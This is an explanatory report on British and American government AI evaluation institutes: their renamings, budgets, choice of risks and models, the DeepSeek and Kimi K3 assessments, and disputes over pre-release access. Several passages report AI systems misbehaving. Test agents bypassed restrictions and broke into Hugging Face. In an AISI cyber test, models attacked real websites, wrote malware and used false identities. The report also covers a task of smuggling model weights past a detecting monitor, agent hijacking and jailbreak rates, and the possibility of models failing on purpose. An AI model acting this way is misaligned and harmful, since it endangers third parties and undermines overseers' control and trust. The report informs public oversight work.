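# Government AI evaluation institutes: how they test frontier models and report trends

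## What government AI evaluation institutes are

Government AI evaluation institutes are public bodies that test the most capable AI models and tell ministers, and sometimes the public, what those models can do and how they might cause harm. Britain and the United States set up the first two in November 2023. By the end of 2025, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada, France, India and Australia had a comparable body or had announced one. Almost none of these institutes has legal power over the companies whose models it tests. Governments see models before the public does mostly because developers agree to show them.

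The institutes focus on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given date. Which models qualify changes quickly, so a frontier model from 2024 would not count as one today.

### Evaluations, agents, checkpoints and open weights

An evaluation is a structured test in which testers set a model tasks, record what it does and score the result. The simplest kind is a list of questions, such as DualChem, which the data company Scale AI built with the US government's testing centre and released on 28 October 2026. DualChem has 600 questions on chemistry that could help someone make medicines or poison people, and Scale tested about 30 frontier models on it. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, the models generally answered about half of the questions correctly, and the best about 67%. The same questions also tested whether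 the models' safeguards held this knowledge back, and Scale found that models usually answered even when they recognised a question as potentially dangerous.

An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps instead of giving a single answer. Software around the model, called a scaffold, gives it tools such as a web browser or a command line and feeds the result of each action back to it. The AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) explained that agents might change the risk, because most worries until then had concerned a model acting as a better search engine for someone with bad intentions, whereas an agent might carry out actions that such a person could not manage alone or as quickly. Agents are also harder to test. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on agent evaluations, told the Associated Press that an agent might book the correct flight but make a huge mistake on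 the way, which testers would find only by reading all its steps (*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House*, 2026).

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model at one point in its training. Developers save many checkpoints, and the one they share with a government tester may be weeks older than the version they release. A test result strictly applies only to the checkpoint tested, and how well it applies to the released version depends on what the developer changed in between.

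Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, so a government needs no permission to test it. The US centre, for example, assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. The drawback of testing only after release is that nobody can recall the weights once people have copied them, whereas a developer can still change an unreleased model in response to test results.

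### Why governments built their own testers

When Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, began leading the team that became the British institute in June 2023, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) employed one AI researcher, by his own account in the 2024 progress report. AI companies had the models, the records of how they had trained them and the results of their own safety tests. A minister who wanted to know whether a new model could help someone make a pathogen had to ask the company that hoped to sell it. The department had no means of checking whether the company's answer was honest, or whether someone had exaggerated a danger.

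AI companies, for their part, lack the classified knowledge about weapons and cyber-attacks that governments hold. This matters because the quality of a test for dangerous knowledge depends on how well its author understands what is dangerous. Hogarth's advisory board included the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and a deputy national security adviser, alongside the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

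The British government of the time also had a political reason for creating the institute. It held that premature or overly broad regulation could damage innovation, and it had passed no AI law. In the meantime, it could build the capacity to measure risks. The institute's job was therefore to inform policymakers, and it began without any rules to enforce.

Hogarth's team had been working as a government taskforce since the summer of 2023. That November, Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including China and the United States, signed a declaration on AI safety. A smaller group of 11 countries agreed with the leading companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, to collaborate on safety evaluations. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute the same month. According to the AI Security Institute's dated list of its own posts,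 it had begun testing models before their release by February 2024. By the end of 2025 it had tested more than 30 models, according to *Our 2025 year in review* by its director, Adam Beaumont (2025).

The American institute was founded the same month under an executive order from President Biden and housed at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. NIST is the Commerce Department's measurement agency, and its technical guidance is voluntary for industry. The two institutes signed an agreement in April 2024 to test models jointly and share what they learned, and late that year they published joint evaluations of one Anthropic model and one OpenAI model.

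### The renamings of 2025 and 2026

Both institutes dropped the word "safety" from their names in 2025, the British one first. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute (AISI). In a letter to a parliamentary committee ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The department created a criminal misuse team inside the institute at the same time. Mark Say noted in *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* that the announcement followed controversy over signs that the government was losing interest in safety, and over its refusal, along with the United States, to sign a new international agreement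 on AI.

On 3 June 2025, according to MeriTalk, commerce secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the US institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". Investing News Network saw the change as a sharp departure from the Biden years, while FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* judged that the body's main role was more or less the same. The list of duties supports this second view, since CAISI would continue to make voluntary agreements with developers, evaluate models for national security risks and help industry write voluntary standards. The tone did change, with more emphasis on foreign competitors and on resisting other countries' regulation.

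CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in the autumn of 2026, the American institute's third name. FedScoop called it "recently renamed" in October, the Associated Press gave CAISI as its former name in November, and NIST's page for CAISSI still lists an assessment under the older abbreviation. The likely cause is an executive order by President Trump. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news': Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence'* reports that the order requires federal agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence", and gives the new term the old term's legal definition. The new name therefore does not mean that the centre tests only machines that surpass people.

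Nor did the mandate change much. In a staff presentation, NIST (2025) had described CAISI as industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing and for research on commercial AI systems. The description of CAISSI in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeats the sentence with "SI" in place of "AI". The centre's tasks are now these:

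- to develop guidelines for the security of AI systems and help industry develop voluntary standards;
- to reach voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyber-attacks, biological threats and chemical weapons;
- to assess American and adversary systems, the use of foreign systems, and any backdoors or other covert malicious behaviour in adversaries' models;
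- to coordinate evaluation methods with the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the intelligence agencies;
- to represent American interests abroad against regulation that the government considers burdensome.

No item on the list lets the centre approve, delay or forbid a model.

It is less certain how much of this the centre can currently do. The Associated Press reported in November 2026 that it had no permanent director. A director appointed in April had lasted only days, and a successor had resigned after a few months. Two unnamed former officials told the AP that the White House had recently asked the centre's leaders to report informally to one of its offices. The AP also reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research and that Congress had begun asking why in August. The halt seems to apply more to its assessments of models than to its guidance. In October,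 CAISI, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency wrote ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which agents evade their operators' controls, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

On 22 July 2026, the prime minister broke up DSIT and distributed its functions among other departments. According to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), responsibility for AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government, along with AI strategy and the adoption of AI in the public sector. AISI kept its name, and its page on the government website confirms the move. Older documents and parts of the institute's own website still place it in DSIT.

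### The national bodies compared

The bodies in the table do not all do the same job. The entries for those outside Britain and the United States describe each government's original arrangements, some of which may have changed since.

| Body | Founding | Parent body | Legal powers over developers | Own testing of models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK: AI Security Institute (AISI) | November 2023 | DSIT; Cabinet Office from July 2026 | None | Yes, often before release |
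| US: CAISSI, formerly CAISI | November 2023 | NIST, in the Commerce Department | None | Yes |
| EU: AI Office | Early 2024 | European Commission | Yes, under the EU's AI Act | Can test, or appoint outside experts |
| Japan: AI Safety Institute | February 2024 | Information-technology Promotion Agency, under the economy ministry | None | In joint tests with other institutes |
| Singapore: AI Safety Institute | May 2024 | Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, with state funding | None | Yes, including joint tests |
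| South Korea: AI Safety Institute | November 2024 | Electronics research institute ETRI, under the science ministry | None of its own | In joint tests with other institutes |
| Canada: Canadian AI Safety Institute | November 2024 | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | None | In joint tests; also funds research |
| France: INESIA | January 2025 | National security secretariat and the enterprise directorate of the economy ministry | None | Through the existing agencies that it coordinates |
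| India: IndiaAI Safety Institute | January 2025 (announcement) | Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology | None | Mainly through partner universities |
| Australia: AI Safety Institute | November 2025 (announcement) | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | None | Part of its announced remit |

The Canadian institute also abbreviates its name to CAISI, so people regularly confuse it with the American centre. Several of these bodies work together in a network that AISI helped to start, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

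### Budgets and staff

AISI has much more funding than the American centre, the other main tester. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported that the British government's June 2025 spending review gave AISI £240 million out of £2 billion for AI. The £2 billion covers 2026-27 to 2029-30, according to Highways Magazine. If AISI's share is spread evenly over the same four years, it has about £60 million a year. The American centre receives $10 million a year, which the Associated Press put at roughly one-eighth of AISI's budget. That implies about $80 million a year for AISI, which is close to £60 million.

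On 24 October 2026, ahead of the annual budget, the government promised AISI an additional £120 million. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* gives no period for the sum, so it cannot simply be added to the yearly figure. The money's purpose is not yet clear either, but according to LBC's *Tech tycoons must not be allowed to ‘let rip’ with AI*, the Treasury said it would help the institute develop standards against AI's risks, which would take AISI somewhat beyond testing.

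The AI Security Institute had a single researcher in June 2023 and more than 30 technical researchers in May 2024. Its home page now gives a count of over 100 technical staff, which excludes policy and operations staff. That count may be some months old, since the page still lists DSIT as the parent department.

### Tester, regulator, standards body, research funder

Nearly all of these institutes test AI models but do not regulate them, although people often call them "AI regulators". A regulator can compel a company to act, by demanding documents, imposing a fine or keeping a product off the market. One agency can do both jobs. The Associated Press drew a comparison with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crash-tests cars and sets national standards based on the results. AISI can test a model if the developer gives it access, but it cannot approve or ban one. If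 it finds a serious weakness, it can tell the developer and brief ministers, and the developer then decides what to do. Among the bodies in the table, only the EU's AI Office is itself a regulator of AI models, although in South Korea the ministry above the institute enforces an AI law.

A standards body does a third kind of work, which is writing down how something should be done, such as how a developer should contain an agent during a test. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, has done this for other technologies for decades, and CAISI's duties reflect that history. CAISI's standards are voluntary unless a law, a contract or a customer requires them. A company that ignores the ten incident practices of October 2026 breaks no rule.

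The fourth role is funding research, which the public sees less of. AISI gives grants to outside scientists. In February 2026 its Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems behave as their developers intend, announced 60 grants and total funding of £27 million from AISI and its partners. The grants support some of the researchers whose methods AISI may later rely on in its own tests, in a field where companies have most of the money and nearly all of the best models.

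Britain may yet give AISI or another body the powers that AISI lacks. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing bypassed their restrictions and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked the AI minister in a letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), whether the government still considered the companies' voluntary commitments sufficient or was considering additional legal requirements.

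## Choosing which risks and which models to test

An institute with limited staff has to decide what to look for before it starts testing. In February 2024, when it had about two dozen researchers, the AI Safety Institute (2024) wrote that it could not evaluate every released model and that its first agenda left out some risks. If nobody tests for a harm, there will be no warning about it, and a minister may easily take the lack of a warning as good news.

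### From a harm to a test

Nobody can test directly whether a model would help criminals shut down a hospital, since the only complete test would be the crime itself. Testers instead work backwards from the harm to a task that they can set safely. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, published in May 2025, describes this route for cyber-attacks, and with small changes it fits most other risks:

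1. Name a harm serious enough to concern a government.
2. State who could cause it, and by what steps.
3. Identify the capability that these people lack and a model might supply.
4. Build a task that needs the same capability, and see whether the model can do it.

Suppose a gang with ordinary technical skill wants to lock a company's computers and demand a ransom, and has already got into one machine on the company's network, perhaps with a stolen password. AISI names "the scaling of profitable cybercrime" among the concerns in its agenda. A tester needs a breakdown of the attack to see what the gang still has to do. Trail of Bits, a security company, made one with AISI in 2023. Its experts divided a cyber-attack into stages and each stage into tasks, such as finding a vulnerability or copying data out of the network, and then scored language models on each task.

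Some of these tasks would hardly hold the gang back. The harder ones are probably writing an exploit (a program that uses a software flaw to take control of a machine) and getting from the first machine to the valuable ones. AISI's agenda calls such capabilities bottlenecks. If a model supplies one of these capabilities, the gang may be able to finish an attack it would otherwise have abandoned.

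Two existing tests can serve as proxies for these capabilities. ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and records how far the model gets towards running its own code on the target. The Last Ones is a cyber range, a simulated corporate network in which the model must complete a chain of 32 attack steps across about 20 machines. According to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to finish it.

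A test task always differs somewhat from the harm it is meant to represent. The Last Ones has no defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm, and its builders deliberately left a way through. A model that finishes it might still fail in an attack on a well-run company.

A mistake in the third step is harder to notice. A model's success at a task adds little danger if criminals could already do the task or look up how. The Trail of Bits exercise could not show whether the models added danger, because experts judged the models' output and nobody measured how novices did without a model. In other early work, the AI Safety Institute (AISI) found that web search and language models often gave people broadly the same information. Models could also coach a user through a problem, which a search engine cannot do, but they were wrong so often that they might make a novice perform worse. By 2025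 AISI was planning studies to compare less skilled people using a model with similar people using only the internet.

The second step has to change when the danger comes from the AI system itself, because there is no criminal to describe. For loss of control, AISI borrows fault tree analysis from the nuclear and aviation industries. Analysts start from an accident and work back through the failures that could lead to it. They then break each dangerous capability into smaller ones and write tests for those. AISI wrote 50 tasks to test the capabilities a model would need to copy itself across the internet. In one, the model had to smuggle out a model's weights while doing a legitimate job, without a second model detecting it.

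### What AISI added and dropped

Before following this procedure, an institute has to choose which harms to start from, and AISI's choice has changed. The table compares its February 2024 list with its May 2025 research agenda and the list in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

| Area | February 2024 | May 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber-attacks | Part of "misuse" | Separate area | Separate area |
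| Chemistry and biology | Part of "misuse" | Separate area, "dual-use science" | Separate area |
| Crime, such as fraud | Not on the list | Separate area | Not on the list |
| Autonomy and loss of control | One area | One area | Two areas |
| Safeguards | Separate area | Under research on solutions | Separate area |
| Effects on people and society | "Societal impacts", including bias | "Societal resilience" and "human influence" | "Societal impacts", without bias |

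Much of the change in the list of risks is regrouping. The Trends Report separates autonomy skills from loss of control, for example, but self-replication appears under both. Crime, however, was a new category. The team that Kyle created in February 2025 works with the Home Office, and one of its first tests measured whether models would answer requests such as how to hide embezzlement from auditors. Crime is missing from the December list, but AISI kept working on it. Its *Updates on AISI's work* includes a post, published the day before the Trends Report, on AI-generated child sexual abuse material, and a method from early 2026 for measuring help with fraud.

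Bias is the clearest loss from AISI's testing. In its 2024 document, AISI described a test in which a language model played a teenager's friend and recommended a career. When researchers told one model that a teenager interested in French and history had affluent parents, it recommended diplomat 93% of the time and historian 4% of the time. When they said the parents were less affluent, it recommended diplomat 13% of the time and historian 74%. AISI chose careers because the advice could affect what a person earns, and it intended to expand its work on societal impacts.

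A year later, the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced that the renamed institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Kyle gave two reasons in his letter to the parliamentary committee. The first was that the capabilities most relevant to national security had clearly risen over the previous 18 months, so the institute should concentrate on the most serious risks. The second was that his department was dealing with bias elsewhere, through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports the development of remedies for discrimination, and through its work on AI assurance.

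Ministers also presented the announcement as no change. Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", and he told the UK Parliament in a written statement that the team had always focused on security. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* called the announcement a significant departure from the founding mandate, which had included "social harms like bias and misinformation". The career test is good evidence for eWeek's view.

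The change had probably begun before the renaming. In October 2024 the AI Security Institute, still under its old name, gave psychological risks, such as models manipulating people's beliefs, as examples of societal impacts. The announcement ruled out work on freedom of speech, but that topic was not on the February 2024 list, and AISI had not said it would work on it. AISI has continued its research on society since 2025, studying how chatbots inform voters, how models persuade and flatter people, and how much they raise productivity at work.

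### The dispute over a security focus

The American centre's list is narrower, covering cyber, biological and chemical risks but not loss of control or effects on users or society. But the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* of June 2025 gave CAISI tasks that AISI does not list, including assessing international competition in AI and foreign influence through adversaries' models. Carvao (2025) saw the American renaming as a turn from long-term risk and public accountability to innovation, speed and competitiveness.

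The main argument against concentrating on security is that a harm can be too small to threaten a country and still reach millions of people. A model that steers poorer teenagers away from well-paid careers, for example, causes no emergency, and their families would probably never find out because each sees only its own conversation. To detect the bias, someone has to ask the model the same question many times with the parents' jobs changed, and developers have little reason to publish unflattering results.

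Defenders of the security focus reply that governments should do the work that needs their classified knowledge. One of AISI's criteria for choosing research is whether a government-backed organisation is best placed to do it. Any university can test the career advice a public chatbot gives, but few could judge whether a model's instructions for making a nerve agent would work. AISI works on such questions with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, and has left the details of its chemical and biological research out of its public agenda.

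This is a good reason to put weapons and cyber-attacks first, but a weaker reason to exclude bias, since AISI kept its research on persuasion and emotional dependence, which needs no secrets either. AISI can also test some models before release, which most universities cannot, and that access would be as useful for finding bias as for finding security weaknesses. Kyle did not describe either of the programmes in his letter as testing frontier models, so there may be no part of the British government that systematically checks unreleased models for unequal treatment.

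### Choosing the models

In 2024 AISI chose models by estimating how likely they were to have harmful capabilities, based on the amount of computing used in training and how accessible the model would be. Training compute is a convenient guide because testers can know or estimate it before running any tests, and models trained with more of it have tended to be more capable. Accessibility matters because more people can use a dangerous capability if the model is widely available. AISI called these measures proxies and hoped to develop more rigorous ones.

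For the Trends Report, AISI focused on the frontier general-purpose language models most likely to be used in high-stakes settings. Specialised models can be dangerous too, and in October 2026 AISI published an assessment of safeguards in open-weight models of proteins.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests open-weight models even when they are not the most capable models, because it wants to see how far capabilities have spread beyond the leading companies and because users can remove these models' safeguards by further training. In July 2026 it selected GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro as candidates for the open-weight model with the strongest cyber capabilities at the time of their release. It found that they performed about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

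Kyle instructed AISI to test models "wherever they come from, open or closed", while President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 specifically directs CAISI to evaluate frontier models from China and publish the results.

### The DeepSeek evaluation

CAISI released its evaluation of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, on 30 September 2025. It compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks. Some of the benchmarks were public, and CAISI had built others with universities and federal agencies.

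NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the American models did better on nearly everything. The gap in performance was largest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than V3.1, the best DeepSeek model. When CAISI used a common jailbreak (a way of getting round a model's refusals), DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models.

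CAISI also tested agents for hijacking, in which someone feeds an agent instructions that divert it from its user's task. Agents built on the same DeepSeek model were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents built on American frontier models. In simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

The hijacking result matters to a company that uses DeepSeek for an email assistant, because the attacker needs no access to the model. The jailbreak result is more relevant to casual misuse than to a determined criminal, who can download an open-weight model and train it to stop refusing.

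Other parts of the evaluation had less to do with safety. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reported that GPT-5-mini cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for the same results. iHLS pointed out that CAISI matched the models by performance rather than size, which seems fair to a buyer who cares about results. CAISI also counted downloads, which had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025.

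Another test used 190 questions on Chinese history and politics, in English and Chinese. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models. CAISI therefore treats the political content of a foreign model's answers as a security matter, while the British government has told AISI not to focus on freedom of speech.

Lutnick said the report showed that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025) highlighted the phrase "adversary AI". On his website, Eric Hartford called the evaluation a political "hit piece" meant to protect corporate power, and objected that there was no evidence of backdoors, spyware or data theft.

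CAISI had not announced finding any of those things, so his objection does not undermine its measurements. It is a stronger objection to Lutnick's conclusion. A lower score in software engineering does not make a model dangerous. The hijacking result is relevant to danger, but a weakness that strangers could exploit is not evidence that DeepSeek intended harm.

CAISI's later assessments make it harder to dismiss the whole series as propaganda. In May 2026 CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 was cheaper than the most cost-competitive American reference model on five of seven benchmarks, a reversal of the general picture a year earlier. The same assessment put V4 about eight months behind the American frontier, although DeepSeek's own figures implied about two. GLM-5.2's developer had reported no results on cyber benchmarks, and CAISI placed the model level with Opus 4.6, an American model released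 in February 2026.

### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

The Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment on 23 July, when Moonshot could still have withheld the weights. TechInformed reported that the company later released them under a custom licence.

This assessment covered only cyber capability and used the two tests described above. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2, until then the leading open-weight model for cyber work, scored 24%. Kimi K3 did not manage to run its own code on the target in any of the 41 tasks, whereas the most cyber-capable models did so in 20 on average. In The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models.

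Kimi K3 nevertheless completed the entire range in one of its ten attempts. The two most reliable closed models had done so in six and seven of ten. TechInformed led with the completed attack, while The Decoder led with the gap between Kimi K3 and the American models. The completed attack matters more than the average for judging danger, because an attacker who runs the model on his own computers can keep trying.

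The comparison may also understate how useful Kimi K3 is to a criminal. UK AISI and CAISI switched off the safeguards of the closed American models to measure their full ability, but the public versions have those safeguards on. Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting exploits or attacks during the tests. A criminal might therefore get more help from Kimi K3 than from the public version of a more capable American model.

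The institutes called their findings on Kimi K3 preliminary. They could run only a few tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and they based their estimate of its overall cyber capability on ExploitBench alone, which made the estimate less certain than those for other models. They concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended business networks on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access.

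### Safety, trade policy or both

The DeepSeek evaluation served both purposes. Hijacking and jailbreaks are safety concerns no matter who made the model, and a business in any country could use the results. The comparisons of cost and adoption helped the Commerce Department argue for American products. Its June 2025 statement had openly tasked CAISI with helping to secure American dominance of international AI standards. The Kimi K3 assessment is much closer to a pure safety exercise. It does not compare prices or political answers, and a British institute that had already planned to test the model shares responsibility for the result.

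CAISI's choice of Chinese models is weak evidence of its motive. In the summer of 2026 the most cyber-capable open-weight models were Chinese, so concern about the spread of dangerous capabilities and concern about Chinese competition would each have led it to test the same models. If an American open-weight model took the lead, the two concerns would lead to different choices, and CAISI would have to decide whether to give that model the same public scrutiny. In the DeepSeek evaluation, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss appeared only as one of the American models for comparison.

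## Getting access to a model before its release

Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their strongest models on computers they control. An institute that wants to test one of those models before release has to ask for access and work with whatever the company agrees to provide. If that access is poor, the institute may easily report that the model is weaker than it is.

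### What a tester needs

The AI Security Institute (AISI) normally accesses an unreleased model through an API, which lets testers send text to the model on the company's computers and receive its answers. The company keeps the weights. According to the appendix to AISI's Trends Report, the models it accesses this way are checkpoints, some of which are not yet public and some of which have different safeguards from the public version.

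Testing an early checkpoint gives the developer time to act on the results. If testers find a month before release that a simple trick makes the model explain how to grow a pathogen, the developer can still retrain the model or add a filter. If they find it the day before, the developer has to either delay the release or release the model with a known weakness. Training continues after an early checkpoint, though, so testers ideally also get a nearly finished version and repeat the most important tests on it.

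Testers also need a version with weaker safeguards, as AISI and CAISI had for the American models in the Kimi K3 comparison. A model that refuses to write an exploit gets the same score as a model that cannot write one, but it might write one if someone later finds a way round the refusals. Testers need the public version too, to find out how hard its safeguards are to beat.

Recent models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers often show customers only a summary of this reasoning text. The full text helps testers interpret a failure. A model that fails a cyber task may lack the skill, have misread the instructions or, in principle, have failed on purpose, and the score is the same in each case. The reasoning is an imperfect record of what the model computed, but without it testers have much less evidence of why the model failed.

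Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on chosen examples. It can remove refusals and bring out abilities that prompts alone do not. In AISI's persuasion research, small open-source models trained specifically to persuade could rival larger and more expensive ones. Someone who stole a closed model's weights could fine-tune it in the same way. AISI often lacks fine-tuning access to the models it tests, and gives this as one reason it may underestimate what they can do at their best.

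Time and computing budget limit every test. AISI usually gives a model ten attempts at each task, and a long task may need many hours of computing per attempt. It does not give models the largest computing budget they could use. Building custom software around a model for a particular test takes engineers' time, and AISI does not always do it. If a company provides a model for only three days, much of the testing is impossible, even with every safeguard removed.

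Governments have rarely published how many days their testers had with a model. AISI and CAISI published their assessment of Kimi K3 seven days after its release, so they had at most seven days to test the released model.

### The voluntary agreements

Britain's access stems from the companies' promise at Bletchley Park, which did not specify which models they would share or when. Politico reported in April 2024 that most of the leading companies had not yet let the British institute test an unreleased model, although the institute had begun some pre-release testing by then.

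In August 2024 the American institute announced written agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that would give it access to major new models before and after their release. That autumn the American and British institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1, mainly for biological, cyber and software skills. They published the results in November and December, warning that they had limited time and resources for the tests.

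AISI now receives models before deployment under voluntary agreements with major developers, according to The Indian Express. The British government also signed general memoranda on AI with Anthropic in February 2025 and OpenAI in July 2025. It published both, and neither is legally binding.

The two governments announced their testing arrangements without publishing the full terms, so outsiders cannot look up how much notice a company must give, which versions it must provide or on what grounds it may refuse. The Trends Report says that AISI often lacked fine-tuning access, but it does not name models or companies, so readers cannot tell which companies provided that access.

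### The dispute of autumn 2026

By the summer of 2026, the American government was restricting who could use the strongest models. Earlier that year, it had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

In September AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee in a letter that the institute did not have Mythos 5.1, the latest version of Anthropic's most powerful model. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to it. De Zoete added that AISI still received some of the world's most capable models early and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

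On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked both OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from British testers until the US government had reviewed them. The letter had made this look like one company's decision about one model. Politico cited a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter, and a British official then confirmed the report to Bloomberg. Neither the White House nor the companies immediately commented, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*.

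The administration official said the White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before American partners received the models. This presumably meant first finding and fixing weaknesses in American computers that a new model could exploit. The official also said this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". That is hard to reconcile with AISI's early test of GPT-6 Astra, unless American testers had finished with Astra first.

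AISI had recently given developers another reason to be careful when it allowed models unrestricted internet access in a July cyber test, and some of them attacked real websites instead of the simulated ones. Eastern Eye reports that one model wrote malicious software and used false identities to try to persuade software owners to install it. AISI suspended further testing of Mythos, tightened its controls and reported the incident to Britain's cybersecurity and data protection authorities. The reported reason for the White House request was different, but the incident shows that lending out a model without its safeguards is also risky.

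British ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access to anything beyond Mythos 5.1. The government said only that the institute continued to work closely with the US government and companies including OpenAI and Anthropic. Kelly described the news as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model, but Mythos 5.1 is the only missing model AISI has publicly named.

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that Washington had reversed its position on Britain's testing of AI models (Reuters, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says*, 2026). The next day Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, "including Gemini 4 Argon". According to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, the Telegraph credited Narayan's lobbying for the reversal.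 Narayan credited a recent summit of ministers and technology executives with King Charles III.

In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write that access returned after 17 days. That is the time between the two press reports. The interruption was probably longer for Anthropic, because de Zoete had written about Mythos 5.1 before Politico's report appeared.

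Gemini 4 Argon is a Google model, while the reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. Narayan did not list the other models, so his statement does not establish that AISI has received Mythos 5.1. When a reporter asked whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country that relies on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", although he was confident that AISI would be able to test the latest models.

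AISI's relations with the companies seem to have continued since then. In late November it sent Prime Minister Andy Burnham an assessment that drew partly on data from OpenAI and Anthropic. Burnham spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind that weekend. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* says he asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them independent evaluation by AISI. He did not announce a law that would require them to cooperate.

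### Models that stay inside the company

Pre-deployment testing is scheduled around a model's release date, which is becoming a worse guide to when the model starts to matter. AISI's directors raised this with the prime minister in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). According to Inc. Russia's account of the letter, companies increasingly use their most powerful models internally for months before releasing them to the public, and may never release some of them. Governments and independent researchers therefore risk learning about real capabilities very late.

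A model can do a lot of work in those months. The letter cites OpenAI's estimate that, on an average day, each of its researchers directs agents that do almost six eight-hour days of work, up from about half a day at the start of the year. If agents produce more code than people can read, the company has to use other AI systems to check it, and a mistake may affect the next generation of models before any outside tester has seen the current one. The figures are OpenAI's own, and AISI acknowledged that it did not know when progress would speed up or by how much.

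A developer can also build up secrets about a model's capabilities before its release. On 30 November Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind recent encryption standards. The attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, but it alarmed cryptographers enough that they formed an emergency review group. Any government that protects its communications with those standards would want to know about such a model long before its release.

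Caution about releasing a model can make the gap longer. The same article reports that many OpenAI and Anthropic employees think their companies' strongest internal models can no longer be released safely. Delaying the release of a dangerous model protects the public from it, but also delays the government test that the release would prompt, and the company's own staff may keep using the model in the meantime.

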